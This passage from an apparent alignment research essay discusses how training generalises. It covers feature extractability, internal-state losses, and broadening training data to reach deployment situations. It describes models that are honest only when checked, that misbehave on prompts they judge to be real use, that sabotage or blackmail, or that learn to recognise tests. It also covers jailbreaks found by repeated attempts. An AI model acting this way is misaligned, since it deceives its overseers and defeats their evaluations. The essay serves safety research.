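When two rules fit the training data equally well, output training can still find the right one if the model learns it more easily. In the toy model of refusal, suppose harm is three times as prominent as rudeness, so that a harmful request has $a = 3$ and a rude one has $b = 1$. Training from zero on requests that are either both harmful and rude or neither ends at the weights (0.3, 0.1). A polite harmful request then scores 0.9 and a rude harmless one 0.1. The model correctly refuses the first and answers the second, even though harm and rudeness always occurred together in the training data.

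Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested this on GPT-2 in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. In one task, a film review began with a rating out of ten, and training rewarded the model for continuing positively if the rating was above six and negatively otherwise. In most of the training data, the word "review" appeared before the rating exactly when the rating was high, so the model could rely on the word instead. They measured how easily a classifier could learn to detect each feature, and compared tasks in which the intended feature was easier to detect than the misleading one with tasks in which it was harder.

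When no training examples separated the intended feature from the misleading one, models usually did better if the intended feature was relatively easy to detect. When it was easiest to detect, they needed no such examples. As it became harder to detect, counterexamples had to make up 1, then 5, then 50 percent of the training data before the models stopped following the misleading feature when the intended one was absent.

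Even then, most models didn't reliably respond to the intended feature when it appeared alone. In the hardest task, some seemed to learn to always write negative text. GPT-2 is a small, old model, and each task had only one misleading feature. Still, the experiment supports the idea that counterexamples matter most when the intended concept is hard to learn.

Training a model on documents that explain a concept may make the concept easier to learn. Li and colleagues, who introduced model spec midtraining, found that a model trained this way needed 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations to reach similar behaviour on their email task. But this advantage may not last through long training on other things, since OpenAI found that midtraining on stories and articles about AI systems had little effect after reasoning training.

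Trainers also have trouble telling which concepts are easy for a large model to learn. Besides honesty, the model may have learned a concept closer to "honesty only when someone can check", and both fit every example that a rater has checked.

### Where these conditions fail

**Rare catastrophic actions.** A model with low average error could still cause a catastrophe, and the trainer can't wait for one to learn from. A loss on the model's internal states might help if warning signs are more common than the action. For example, if a model considers sabotage in one task in 1,000 but carries it out in one in a million, there are 1,000 times as many cases to train on. However, training against the warning signs could hide them without preventing the sabotage, and the developer would still need evidence beyond test results that the remaining risk was small enough.

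The case for aligning internal states is strongest when people can't judge the outputs, as with the hard questions about the vault. But people have to find an honesty direction using questions they *can* check, so the data used to find it also leaves out the questions they can't. Existing lie detectors did much worse on models trained to lie than on models prompted to lie.

The coverage bound assumes that $k$ is reasonably small, but an attacker looks for inputs where the model fails and uses only those. A model with an error rate of 0.1 percent in training can fail nearly every time once an attacker finds the right prompt. Jones and colleagues found that prompts a model usually refuses can produce harmful answers if someone tries them often enough. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of producing a harmful answer, 100 attempts have a 63 percent chance of producing at least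 one.

Training internal states may protect against more attacks than training outputs, because every attack has to act through those states, and there may be fewer kinds of harmful state than kinds of harmful prompt. The experimental results are mixed. Training internal states on moral categories made models more robust than output training did, but BCT, which trains outputs, blocked far more jailbreaks than its internal counterpart.

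Suppose a model misbehaves only on prompts it classifies as real use rather than training, and it classifies one training prompt in 10,000 as real use. Its error rate in training is then at most 0.01 percent. If it classifies 90 percent of deployment prompts as real use, such prompts are 9,000 times as common in deployment as in training, and its error rate there can be as high as 90 percent.

An internal loss is computed on the same prompts as an output loss, so it helps only if the model's states on those prompts reveal what it would do elsewhere. Those states might include a plan to behave differently later, or the misbehaviour might leave no trace until the model meets a situation it treats as real. Researchers could also use internal states to make training cover more situations. If they could find the right direction for "this is a test", they could steer the model away from it during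 training and then score the outputs as usual, which would be output training under more realistic conditions.

### Training on a broader range of situations

In all of these cases, the training data differ from deployment in an important way. The obvious remedy is to broaden the data. For example, a developer that wants a model to accept human oversight could train it on decisions about oversight instead of hoping that good behaviour in small chat tasks will extend to them.

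Trainers can broaden the training by adding new kinds of decision, such as what to do when the model could gain power or escape correction. They can also broaden it by varying details that shouldn't matter, such as prompt length or the tools available, so that the model's good behaviour doesn't depend on them.

A small amount of new data can greatly tighten the coverage bound. If tool tasks are 20 percent of deployment and absent from training, no finite $k$ exists. Making them 1 percent of training brings $k$ down to 20, and making them 5 percent brings it down to 4. With a training error rate of 0.1 percent, the deployment error is at most 2 percent in the first case and 0.4 percent in the second.

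To test whether varying details helps, Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to training environments with harmful requests in ordinary chats. The users' requests stayed the same and the model never needed the tools, but it still improved somewhat faster on tests of blackmail and sabotage than a model trained without these changes.

Training can't cover every situation, since just thirty yes-or-no features give about a billion combinations. But a model doesn't need to see them all if it learns that most of the features are irrelevant, and the experiment with unused tools suggests that variation in the training data can teach this. The trainer still has to think of the relevant features, or find a process that produces them without anyone thinking of them.

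Another objection is that training a model on the situations where it failed may fix only those situations, which can then no longer serve as a fair test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after Anthropic trained it on scenarios resembling its blackmail tests, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The two models also differed in other ways. Kutasov and colleagues found something similar in a more controlled experiment, where a model trained on ethical advice to users did better on a broad assessment of behaviour than one trained on a much larger set of test-like scenarios. It seems better to add more varied data that doesn't resemble the tests, and to keep some kinds of situation out of training altogether.

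Invented high-stakes scenarios may also look artificial. A model could learn to recognise them and behave well only there, which would improve its test results without making it safer in real use. OpenAI raises a related concern that midtraining on documents about AI alignment might make models better at recognising tests rather than improve their behaviour.

Finally, a person or a model has to supply good responses to the new situations. In the advice data, Claude drafted each response and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution. Without the rewriting, the misalignment rate after training was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent. One reason to train on the rewritten responses, rather than have the deployed model use the same process, is that the trained model can respond well without drafting and rewriting every time. But for decisions that neither people nor current models can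 judge well, adding scenarios will also add mistakes to the training data.

Some internal losses don't need correct responses, which makes it easier to broaden the training data. A trainer could collect unlabelled prompts from deployment, including questions that nobody can answer, and push the model's states on them along an honesty direction. Training would then cover a wider range of inputs, but the trainer would have to trust the direction on the questions where nobody can check it.
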